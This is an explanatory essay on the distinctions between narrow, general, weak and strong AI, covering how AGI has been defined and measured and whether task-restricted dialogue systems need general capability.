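# Narrow and general AI, and whether task-restricted dialogue systems can be useful without general capability

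## What narrow, general, weak and strong AI mean

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) does one kind of task, or a few related tasks, such as playing chess or taking restaurant bookings. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of tasks, and most writers judge that range against what people can do. The terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" come from philosophy and concern whether a computer program can have a mind, but many writers use "weak" to mean "narrow" and "strong" to mean "general".

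These terms matter to the practical question of whether a conversational program that does only one job can be useful without general intelligence. When people first argued that it could, general AI seemed far off, and a one-job program could do nothing else. Most such assistants now run on models with broad abilities, and their owners restrict them to one job. Both kinds are called "narrow", although they differ in almost everything an owner would care about.

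"Artificial intelligence" is itself a loose term. John McCarthy coined it in a funding proposal, written with three colleagues, for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it was a marketing term from the start and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, translate, recommend films and match photographs of faces. Because the term is so broad, adjectives added to it, such as "narrow" and "strong", unsurprisingly cause confusion too.

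### Strong and weak AI

The philosopher John Searle (1980) introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* with the words "what I will call", which strongly suggests that he coined them. Weak AI, which he also called "cautious" AI, is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind because they let researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the view that a computer running the right program has a mind, that it literally understands things, and that the program thereby explains how people understand them. Searle had no objection to weak AI and wrote the article to argue against strong AI.

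His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. If a story described a man who ordered a hamburger, got it burned to a crisp and stormed out without paying, the program would answer that he did not eat the hamburger, though the story never said so. It could do this because its programmers had given it information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that the program understood the story.

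Searle tested that claim by imagining himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, together with rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols by shape alone. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and the rules a program, but he doesn't know this. He follows the rules and hands symbols back. In time nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

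The best-known reply is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders respond that the memorised rules form a separate subsystem that understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle thought this begged the question, since the only reason to believe in such a subsystem is that the man produces the right answers. His objection is fair, but the same charge can be made against him. He relies on the man's own sense that he understands no Chinese, which someone who believes in the separate subsystem would also expect the man to have.

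The distinction between narrow and general AI does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. Schank's program was very narrow, dealing with restaurant stories, yet its admirers made the strong claim for it. Searle said his argument would apply to any computer simulation of human mental phenomena, so a program's breadth makes no difference to it. One can also believe that a machine able to do every human job would have no mind. Searle uses "weak AI" to mean a view about what computers contribute to the study of the mind, not a type of machine. A chess engine is relevant to that view only if somebody uses it to study how people think.

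### Where "AGI" and "narrow AI" came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race that nobody could keep stable. He used the term for software that could take over from human brains in running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He defined it as AI that matches or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that people could use in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. He added that such systems would not have to be "conscious", so his definition deliberately leaves out Searle's question.

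The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, rather than Gubrud's paper, spread the term. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm but found no better option. Peter Voss's chapter *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002) supports that date, since it went online that August with the new term in its text and in the subtitle of the forthcoming book. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, and he has invited anyone who knows of an earlier use to tell him. On present evidence, Gubrud used the term first and Legg later came up with it independently.

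Goertzel also explains why the editors decided against "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was then using for nearly the same idea. The opposite of strong is weak, and it seemed needlessly rude to call existing programs weak when IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, played strongly. Searle had also already given the phrase a different meaning, which Goertzel summarizes slightly inaccurately. Goertzel describes strong AI as Searle's hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind should count as having one, but Searle framed it as a claim about programs and named it in order to refute it.

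"Narrow AI" is harder to date. The usual citation is Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but if Goertzel remembers correctly, this was not the first use. He recalls Kurzweil already pairing "strong" with "narrow" while the editors were looking for a title for *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. That book's opening chapter, by Pennachin and Goertzel, puts the phrase in quotation marks and says most of the field's work "might be called" narrow AI, as if the label had not yet settled. The term probably came into use in the early 2000s among people who wanted to build general AI, as a name for the rest of the field's work.

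Pennachin and Goertzel listed chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem proving as narrow areas, and acknowledged that some of the programs were extremely successful. But they argued that solving such problems one at a time contributes less towards general intelligence than the field assumed, because the best way to build an ability in isolation often differs from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. They defined AGI as a program that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings". This brought back the question about minds, which Gubrud had kept out of the definition of AGI only a few years earlier. Voss defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, and did not mention feelings.

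### Three ways of being narrow

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values. Engineers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The finished model can translate, summarise, answer questions and write code without being rebuilt for each use, which makes it a general-purpose model, also a legal category in the European Union. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to a particular job or manner. Steering a model with a prompt, a set of written instructions it receives along with the user's words, takes fewer resources.

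A task-restricted dialogue system converses with people only to complete a defined set of tasks, such as changing a flight. Open-domain dialogue has no fixed subject or task.

People who call a system narrow may mean that its developers trained it on one kind of data, that it can do only one kind of task, or that its owner permits it to do only one kind of task. For most of the history of AI the difference hardly mattered, because a program built for one job could do only that job, so its owner had no need to restrict it. The table applies each sense to five systems.

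| System | Training | Competence | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Narrow: chess positions, or no training where programmers wrote the rules | Narrow: choosing chess moves | No limit needed |
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow: amino-acid sequences and known structures | Narrow: estimating a protein's shape | No limit needed |
| Scripted booking bot | None: people wrote the script | Narrow: collecting the details of a booking | No limit needed |
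| Airline help desk on a large language model | Broad: text on almost every subject | Broad: most things that people do with text | Narrow: flights, bags, refunds |
| Open chatbot on a large language model | Broad: text on almost every subject | Broad: most things that people do with text | Broad, apart from a list of refusals |

The help desk is narrow only in what it is permitted to do. Without its instructions and filters, it would be the open chatbot in the bottom row. Removing restrictions from the booking bot would have no comparable effect, because it has no hidden abilities. The booking bot's owner has to worry about customers asking for things it cannot do, while the airline running the help desk has to worry about requests that the model can handle but the airline would rather it didn't.

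The difference also affects what counts as evidence. A scripted bot that takes bookings reliably shows directly that a conversational program can be useful without general capability. A successful help desk built on a broad model is much weaker evidence, because its success may depend on that model's general capability. For example, a customer might write three rambling sentences about a missed connection, a sick child and a hotel voucher, and the system may handle the message only because its training covered much more than airline business. The help desk's usefulness shows that a general model can be worth restricting, but not whether the job needed one.

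The training column is the weakest of the three, because someone could object that a language model also learns from one kind of data, text. But text is a format that can carry chess games, case law and cooking instructions, so training on it need not limit a model to one subject, as training on a single subject usually does. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Boris Kriuk, 2026) makes a similar point, arguing that calling such a model narrow because it "only does language" makes the idea of a single domain meaningless.

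"General" also needs care. Bender separates three notions of generalisation that machine-learning researchers tend to confuse. The first is how well a system handles data that its developers did not use to build it, and even a very narrow system can generalise in this sense. The second is whether the same type of algorithm works on different kinds of training data. One method might work for both proteins and speech, though each trained system would still be specialised. The third is the hope for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as a person, which she considers scientifically and socially harmful to pursue. These distinctions help readers avoid a common mistake, in which a company points to one method behind many products and lets the audience conclude that there is a single, flexible machine.

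She goes further and says that programs for folding proteins, playing chess, translating and producing text are all separate, purpose-built systems. This fairly describes the specialised programs she cites for proteins and chess. It fits translation less well, because a single language model now translates and also does the other work with text. Her description omits this breadth within one trained system, which distinguishes the bottom two rows of the table from the rest, whether or not one calls it "intelligence".

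Fine-tuning makes the distinction between the columns slightly less clear. An airline could train its model further on thousands of old customer conversations, and as Kriuk notes, fine-tuning on a new task frequently makes a model worse at earlier ones. If that happened, the help desk would have lost some competence as well as permission, but it would still be far more capable than the booking bot.

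### Defining narrowness by who does the adapting

Kriuk proposes that we stop counting tasks. His book is a conceptual monograph and reports no experiments, so it should be judged as a proposal about how to use words. He calls a system narrow in a given setting if any change in the setting that calls for different behaviour requires a change "produced by a human acting on S from outside", where S is the system, rather than one the system makes itself.

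When the airline in the earlier help desk example introduces a new baggage fee, someone on the staff rewrites the instructions, replaces the document the model uses and checks a sample of answers. Similarly, when a factory changes its lighting, an image classifier may fail until an engineer retrains it. Both systems are narrow because a person does the adapting. In Kriuk's view, they differ in how many tasks people can tune them to, but hardly at all in how far they adapt themselves. He concludes that general-purpose models are mostly narrow, while granting that they cover a huge range of tasks, often about as well as a competent human generalist.

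He allows for degrees, and offers an index to measure them:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose before the system can work on a task from a stated range, h_max is the same number for a specialised system tuned entirely by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialised system's. Suppose the specialised system needs 50 settings, while the help desk needs 10 and performs 95 per cent as well. The index is then (1 − 0.2) × 0.95, or 0.76. A score of 1 would mean that the system needs no human settings and performs as well as the specialised one. Real figures would be hard to agree on because people would have to decide what counts as a setting. Kriuk admits that the measure is crude and that developers could game it by hiding human choices in constants fixed during training. A later version in the same book averages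 the degree to which the system chooses each setting itself, giving more weight to important settings, and excludes performance, which is reported separately.

The proposal usefully draws attention to work that product descriptions leave out: writing prompts, maintaining documents, watching for errors and retraining models when the world changes. An organisation that buys a help desk also pays for that work, however capable the model is. The definition also avoids the awkward question of how many tasks a system must perform before it stops being narrow.

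The losses seem larger. Breadth disappears, so a chess engine and an open chatbot can fall into the same category even though only the chatbot can draft a letter. A system can also be as adaptive as possible within its domain yet extremely narrow by any ordinary standard. Kriuk's own example is an equation-solving program that picks all its own settings for one family of equations but fails completely on another.

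The word "any" is also ambiguous. If a system is narrow only when every needed change has to come from a person, then a chatbot that switches to Spanish because the customer wrote in Spanish is not narrow, since it made that change itself. If one change that needs a person is enough, it is hard to think of a system that would not be narrow, and even a new employee whose manager explains the refund policy would seem to qualify. Kriuk partly addresses this by appealing to degrees, and he counts a model's adjustment to examples in the conversation as partial adaptation. But then his argument rests mostly on the index, not on the yes-or-no definition.

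The definition measures how independent a system is from engineers. That is worth measuring and could be added to the table as a fourth column alongside the other three. Someone deciding whether to put a one-job assistant on a phone line first needs to know what the system can do and what it may do, and soon after that, who will keep it up to date.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. A well-known quip, usually attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. The standard example is chess, which people long regarded as a test of intellect. When Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics replied that the machine had won by brute-force calculation and understood nothing. Reading printed text and recognising speech were also once central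 problems of AI and now count as ordinary engineering. The historian Pamela McCorduck called the pattern an odd paradox, since it leaves AI researchers with only the problems they have not yet solved.

Once a task is solved, people may stop calling it AI, as they more or less have with text scanning, or they may start calling it "narrow" AI. "General" then refers only to what remains undone, so the statement that only narrow AI works becomes true by definition, whatever the machines can do. In a recent example, Kriuk writes that narrow AI is the only form anyone has ever deployed at scale, and he includes large language models in that. His definition almost guarantees this conclusion, since every product in wide use has engineers looking after it.

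People sometimes have good reason to stop treating a task as a test of general intelligence once a machine can do it. Before there were strong chess programs, it was reasonable to think that playing at championship level required broad intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it does not, and people who then changed their minds had learned something about chess. The same reasoning is weaker when applied to a language model, because a single system can translate, summarise and program. Even if none of these tasks requires general intelligence by itself, judging them separately doesn't account for one system doing them all.

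Funding also affects what people call AI. During AI winters, when funding was poor, researchers often kept working on speech, vision or planning but avoided calling it "artificial intelligence". In good times, people apply the name to almost anything. Bender sees this as a sales pitch, because using one name for many products suggests a single technology that can do everything.

People often call AI systems "narrow" when they already work, so the word has come to suggest disappointment, which the systems don't always deserve. Kriuk wants the field to move beyond narrow AI but still credits it with three advantages. It behaves predictably on familiar kinds of input, its clear boundaries let engineers test or replace one part without redesigning the rest, and it performs better for the same computing power when a task is stable and well understood. Handling calls to a booking line is often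 a task of this kind.

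## How general intelligence is defined, and whether people and current models have it

An open chatbot is broader than a chess engine, but people disagree about how broad a system has to be to count as general. Some researchers count the tasks a system can already do, while others measure how quickly it learns new ones. Many compare the system with a person, which raises the question of whether people are general themselves. A model can meet one of these standards and fall well short of another.

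### Success in any environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, later developed a definition with Marcus Hutter that doesn't refer to people. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the coins and rules are the environment, and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

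The formal version adds up an agent's success across every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, meaning its complete rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, and μ is one environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. Σ sums weight times reward over all the environments, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

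There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will tend to do well in simple environments, which count for more in its score.

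Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It excels only at chess, which has little weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe, and it achieves almost nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards after which observations. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

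However, the formula does not always score a broadly capable agent above a specialist. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so that their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the other two gets 0.5 overall. An all-rounder that scores 0.5 in each gets 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8), or 0.4375, and would need to score more than about 0.57 in each to beat the specialist.

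*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score on the full measure similarly depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about the length of a dozen typed characters. A high score therefore mostly shows breadth across very simple environments, which is very different from what people mean when they ask whether a machine could run an office.

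Complexity also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to write the descriptions. An environment may have a short program in one language and a longer one in another. Computer scientists can usually ignore this difference because a fixed-length program can translate one language into the other, and its extra bits hardly matter when programs are long. They can matter a great deal in Legg and Hutter's formula, where ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. In the example with three environments, a language that swapped the complexities of the first and third would cut the specialist's score from 0.5 to 0.125 and leave the all-rounder's unchanged.

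Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could shift in this way, but expected the effect on highly intelligent machines to be minor if the reference machine was simple. But Hutter later concluded with Leike, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that the measure is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

Nobody can calculate the exact score either, because no program can work out K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a workable substitute and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter did not think the lack of an exact calculation counted against the definition. They note that mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible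 regularity. This is a fair defence of a theoretical ideal, but it doesn't help anyone compare two real systems.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If that objection is right, the choice of weights is arbitrary, but some weights must still be chosen because there are infinitely many environments.

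### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to judging a system's intelligence by its skills. Developers can give a system skill at almost any task through enough built-in knowledge or practice, and it may still be unable to cope with anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a stated range of tasks. A fair comparison of two systems must account for what each knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it has had (its experience), and how far the new tasks differ from what it practised on (the generalisation difficulty). If both start with similar knowledge and go through similar training, the one that gains more skill is more intelligent.

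Chollet also made a set of puzzles to put the idea into practice. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Since each puzzle has its own rule and very few examples, knowing many facts should help little.

Legg and Hutter raised the same question by asking whether a young child, who adapts quickly, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do more. Their formula gives some credit for fast learning, because a slow learner collects less reward while it learns. But they refused to penalize an agent for using more computing power, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. Chollet's definition mainly concerns knowledge and practice rather than computing power, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

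His definition is difficult to apply to large language models because someone must decide whether a model's training text counts as experience or as prior knowledge that it brings to each conversation. The model looks like an inefficient learner if the text is experience, since it has needed far more than any person could read in a lifetime. But if the text is prior knowledge, a model that picks up an unfamiliar card game from three paragraphs of rules looks like a fast learner. In either case, developers seldom publish enough about their training data for outsiders to correct for it.

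*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, grants that learning efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. An elderly judge might be slow to learn anything new and still reason superbly about a difficult case. Most people would call her intelligent because of what she can do now.

### Levels of performance and breadth

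Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a more practical scheme, "Levels of AGI", in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects competing definitions, compares the scheme to the standard levels of driving automation. The scheme is a grid that rates systems by performance and generality. The lowest performance level is for systems that involve no AI, and the next, "Emerging", means roughly the standard of an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody.

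Each level has a narrow version, for systems that handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general version, for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level. The grid's main advantage is that it separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do, which people often confuse.

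Two papers disagree about where the grid puts chatbots. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that Morris and colleagues class the leading language models of around 2024 as "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues class current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as AGI of any level. Both labels could fit a single model if it matched skilled adults at writing short essays but did no better than an unskilled person across a wide range of work. The name "Emerging AGI" adds to the confusion because it's unclear whether an emerging AGI already is one.

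Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that breadth comes in degrees and that two columns hide most of them. They want to know how general a system is, since a fault in a highly specialised one will probably stay within its own sector, while a general one can carry the same fault into many. They propose a scale with six levels:

| Level | Breadth | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No ability in any domain | None |
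| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that call on different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | None |
| G.5 | All of them | None |

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the DeepMind grid with an extra column, "broad", between narrow and general.

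The finer scale is an improvement, but someone must still decide where one domain ends and the next begins. Writing a refund letter and writing a sonnet could count as one domain or two. The scale also drops the performance standard, which Morris and colleagues were right to include. They define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard, so a system's breadth depends on that standard. A chatbot may match an unskilled person on a very wide range of tasks but match an expert on a fairly narrow one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel refer to "mastery" and to operating "successfully" without fixing a standard. They put ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same level of generality, although they describe the second as much better at long sequences of work. They record that difference on separate scales for autonomy and goal complexity.

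They also observe that the same underlying model can have very different profiles, depending on its tools and surroundings. The restricted airline help desk from the earlier example would probably sit at G.2 as a product, while the model inside it sits at G.3.

### The abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its scoring is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to design intelligence tests. The theory grew out of more than a century of statistical work on test results, and it divides human intelligence into broad abilities and each of these into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and scored two OpenAI models.

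| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
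| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each row combines smaller tests. In on-the-spot reasoning, 4 points are for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting task in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from simple feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 got zero for adaptation, half marks for induction and full marks for the rest.

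The most striking result is that both models scored zero for memory storage. The tests check whether a model can recall, for example, the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before, or an address from earlier in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, since the models have to relearn the context in every interaction. The figures cover one model from 2023 and one from 2025, so they don't show how a newer model would score.

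*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging the ten scores allows exceptional strength in one ability to hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, has the opposite problem, because GPT-5's one zero would reduce its total to zero, the same as a much less capable system's.

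Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that giving the abilities equal weight is also a choice. Speed counts for as much as reasoning, and a reader who cared mainly about office work might reasonably ignore rhythm and musical judgement. The framework also describes tasks without supplying a fixed test. This protects it from developers who train their models on the test questions, but makes scores less precise, since two people could grade the same model differently.

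Only someone who had mastered every ability on the list would score 100, and a college degree is not enough. A history graduate who has forgotten her calculus and can't keep a beat would fall short. If AGI requires a full score, many well-educated adults don't have general intelligence either, which conflicts with the definition's wording.

Psychologists define general intelligence differently. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor, or *g*, is the statistical term for what the tests have in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this work, though it mentions Hendrycks and colleagues as drawing on it. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, borrow the list of abilities more than the correlations between them. A psychologist would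 expect a person with full marks in mathematics to have at least some ability to remember the previous day. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics but lacks that ability, so it's far from certain that categories derived from human scores divide up a machine's abilities correctly.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) is a later Google DeepMind proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, again with Legg as a co-author. They list ten faculties, including learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, rather than a single total. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on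 each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

Comparing systems with real people is clearly better than using a score of 100 that perhaps no individual has ever reached. Burnell and colleagues also want the test questions kept private and the results checked by outsiders. But their scheme is still a plan. The profiles they print are of imaginary systems, and they say good tests are badly lacking for metacognition, attention and social cognition, as well as for learning, which Chollet regards as the essence of intelligence.

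### Are people general?

Most of these schemes assume that people have general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Yann LeCun, a prominent machine-learning researcher who co-wrote the paper, had already made the same claim in public.

Goldfeder and colleagues think that people call themselves general for two reasons. An ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as planning a trip, climbing stairs and reading a face, and humans as a species can apparently specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both arguments circular, because people who make them define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans have it. On their account, evolution made people good at what survival required, so walking feels easier than chess,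 although chess is much easier for a computer. People feel general because they don't notice the tasks they can't do.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever. Any good chess program would beat him, and such programs are no longer very hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. They also mention echolocation, which some animals do well and people do not. Legg and Hutter had already expressed a milder version of this suspicion, calling the human brain "quite specialised" because much of it deals with information from the human senses. They wondered whether people would score much higher on their measure than some learning programs.

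Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected LeCun's claim in a post on X in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that no real system can excel at everything, but argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

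Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is approximately equivalent to a Turing machine, which they regard as far from obvious, people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Hassabis relies on an idealised brain with unlimited resources, but by a similar idealisation an old laptop with endless storage could also run any program. Running a program that someone else has supplied is different from learning to solve the problem, as Searle's man in the Chinese room illustrates. The claim that people could learn anything computable therefore needs separate evidence, which an analogy with Turing machines doesn't provide.

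The appeal to all possible problems seems weaker still. The vast majority of possible functions have no pattern, so no learner could do better than memorise them entry by entry. Nobody would want them solved, so failing at them is hardly a limitation. The chess example is about performance, not breadth. Carlsen loses to the program, but he can also learn a new card game, negotiate with a landlord and cook dinner. On the DeepMind grid, a program can be superhuman but narrow, while a person is competent and general.

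The charge of circularity still stands, and it is serious. Researchers choose the tasks for their tests largely because people do them, so the tests could hardly show that people are narrow. The sensible conclusion is that people are general relative to the range of things they care about. This modest claim may be enough for a definition of AGI, because most people who want AGI want help with those things. Goldfeder and colleagues would reply that a field should not name its goal with an inaccurate word, and that the belief in human generality has already led people to set the goal too low, by aiming to imitate humans.

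They instead propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can adapt to beat humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, which they acknowledge is close to Chollet's definition. They rightly focus on learning rather than lists of skills. But "any task humans can do" is about as broad as the definitions they reject, even though they urge the field to embrace specialisation. They also don't specify what makes a task useful. They argue separately that useful AI need not be general, and this argument doesn't depend on whether people are general.

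One of their criticisms of other definitions seems mistaken. They call Legg and Hutter's measure infeasible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method is best for every problem. The theorem concerns averages in which all problems count equally, but Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, so a method that looks for simple patterns has a real advantage. Their measure does have other serious problems, as Hutter's later work shows.

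### Are current models general?

In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published an essay titled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks took a similar position in *Nature*, saying in their title that "the evidence is clear" on whether AI already has human-level intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues cite both as signs of how confused the term has become. They object to Chen and his co-authors that language alone is not enough for intelligence, and they cite a test once suggested by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The test is weak evidence that intelligence requires physical ability, since a person who cannot move may still be highly intelligent. Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues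 deliberately leave physical skills out of their definitions. The test better supports the view that intelligence requires adaptation, because every kitchen is different and a visitor has to find the cups, work out the machine and cope when there are no filters.

Much of the dispute comes from differences over how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes one definition under which an AI must perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues require only that an AI match a well-educated adult, and they object to economic definitions because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about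 whether it is AGI if one compares it with an ordinary adult and the other with the smartest humans.

If breadth at a modest standard is enough, large language models have had a good claim to general intelligence for some time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5 among the systems that work across several different domains. If a general system must also learn from experience and retain what it learned, the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 count heavily against those two models. The disagreement over learning seems more important, because a person who never remembered a previous working day could hold very few jobs, however much they knew. Newer systems may do better, and this can be tested, unlike disputes about the word "general".

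The answer also depends on what one tests. A language model in use comes with a harness, the surrounding software that gives it instructions, tools and files and passes its output along. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work, the parts may be hard to separate, and a model's results without the harness are a poor guide to the product people will use. They admit that, oddly, the intelligence one attributes to a model then depends on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test. If the system has web access, a question meant to measure what it remembers about history will measure how well it searches. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the people in the comparison group the same tools.

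Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids, which they call "capability contortions". A model with no lasting memory can reread a huge amount of text at the start of each task, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. They warn that these workarounds are inefficient, fail on tasks that take days or weeks, and create a false impression of generality.

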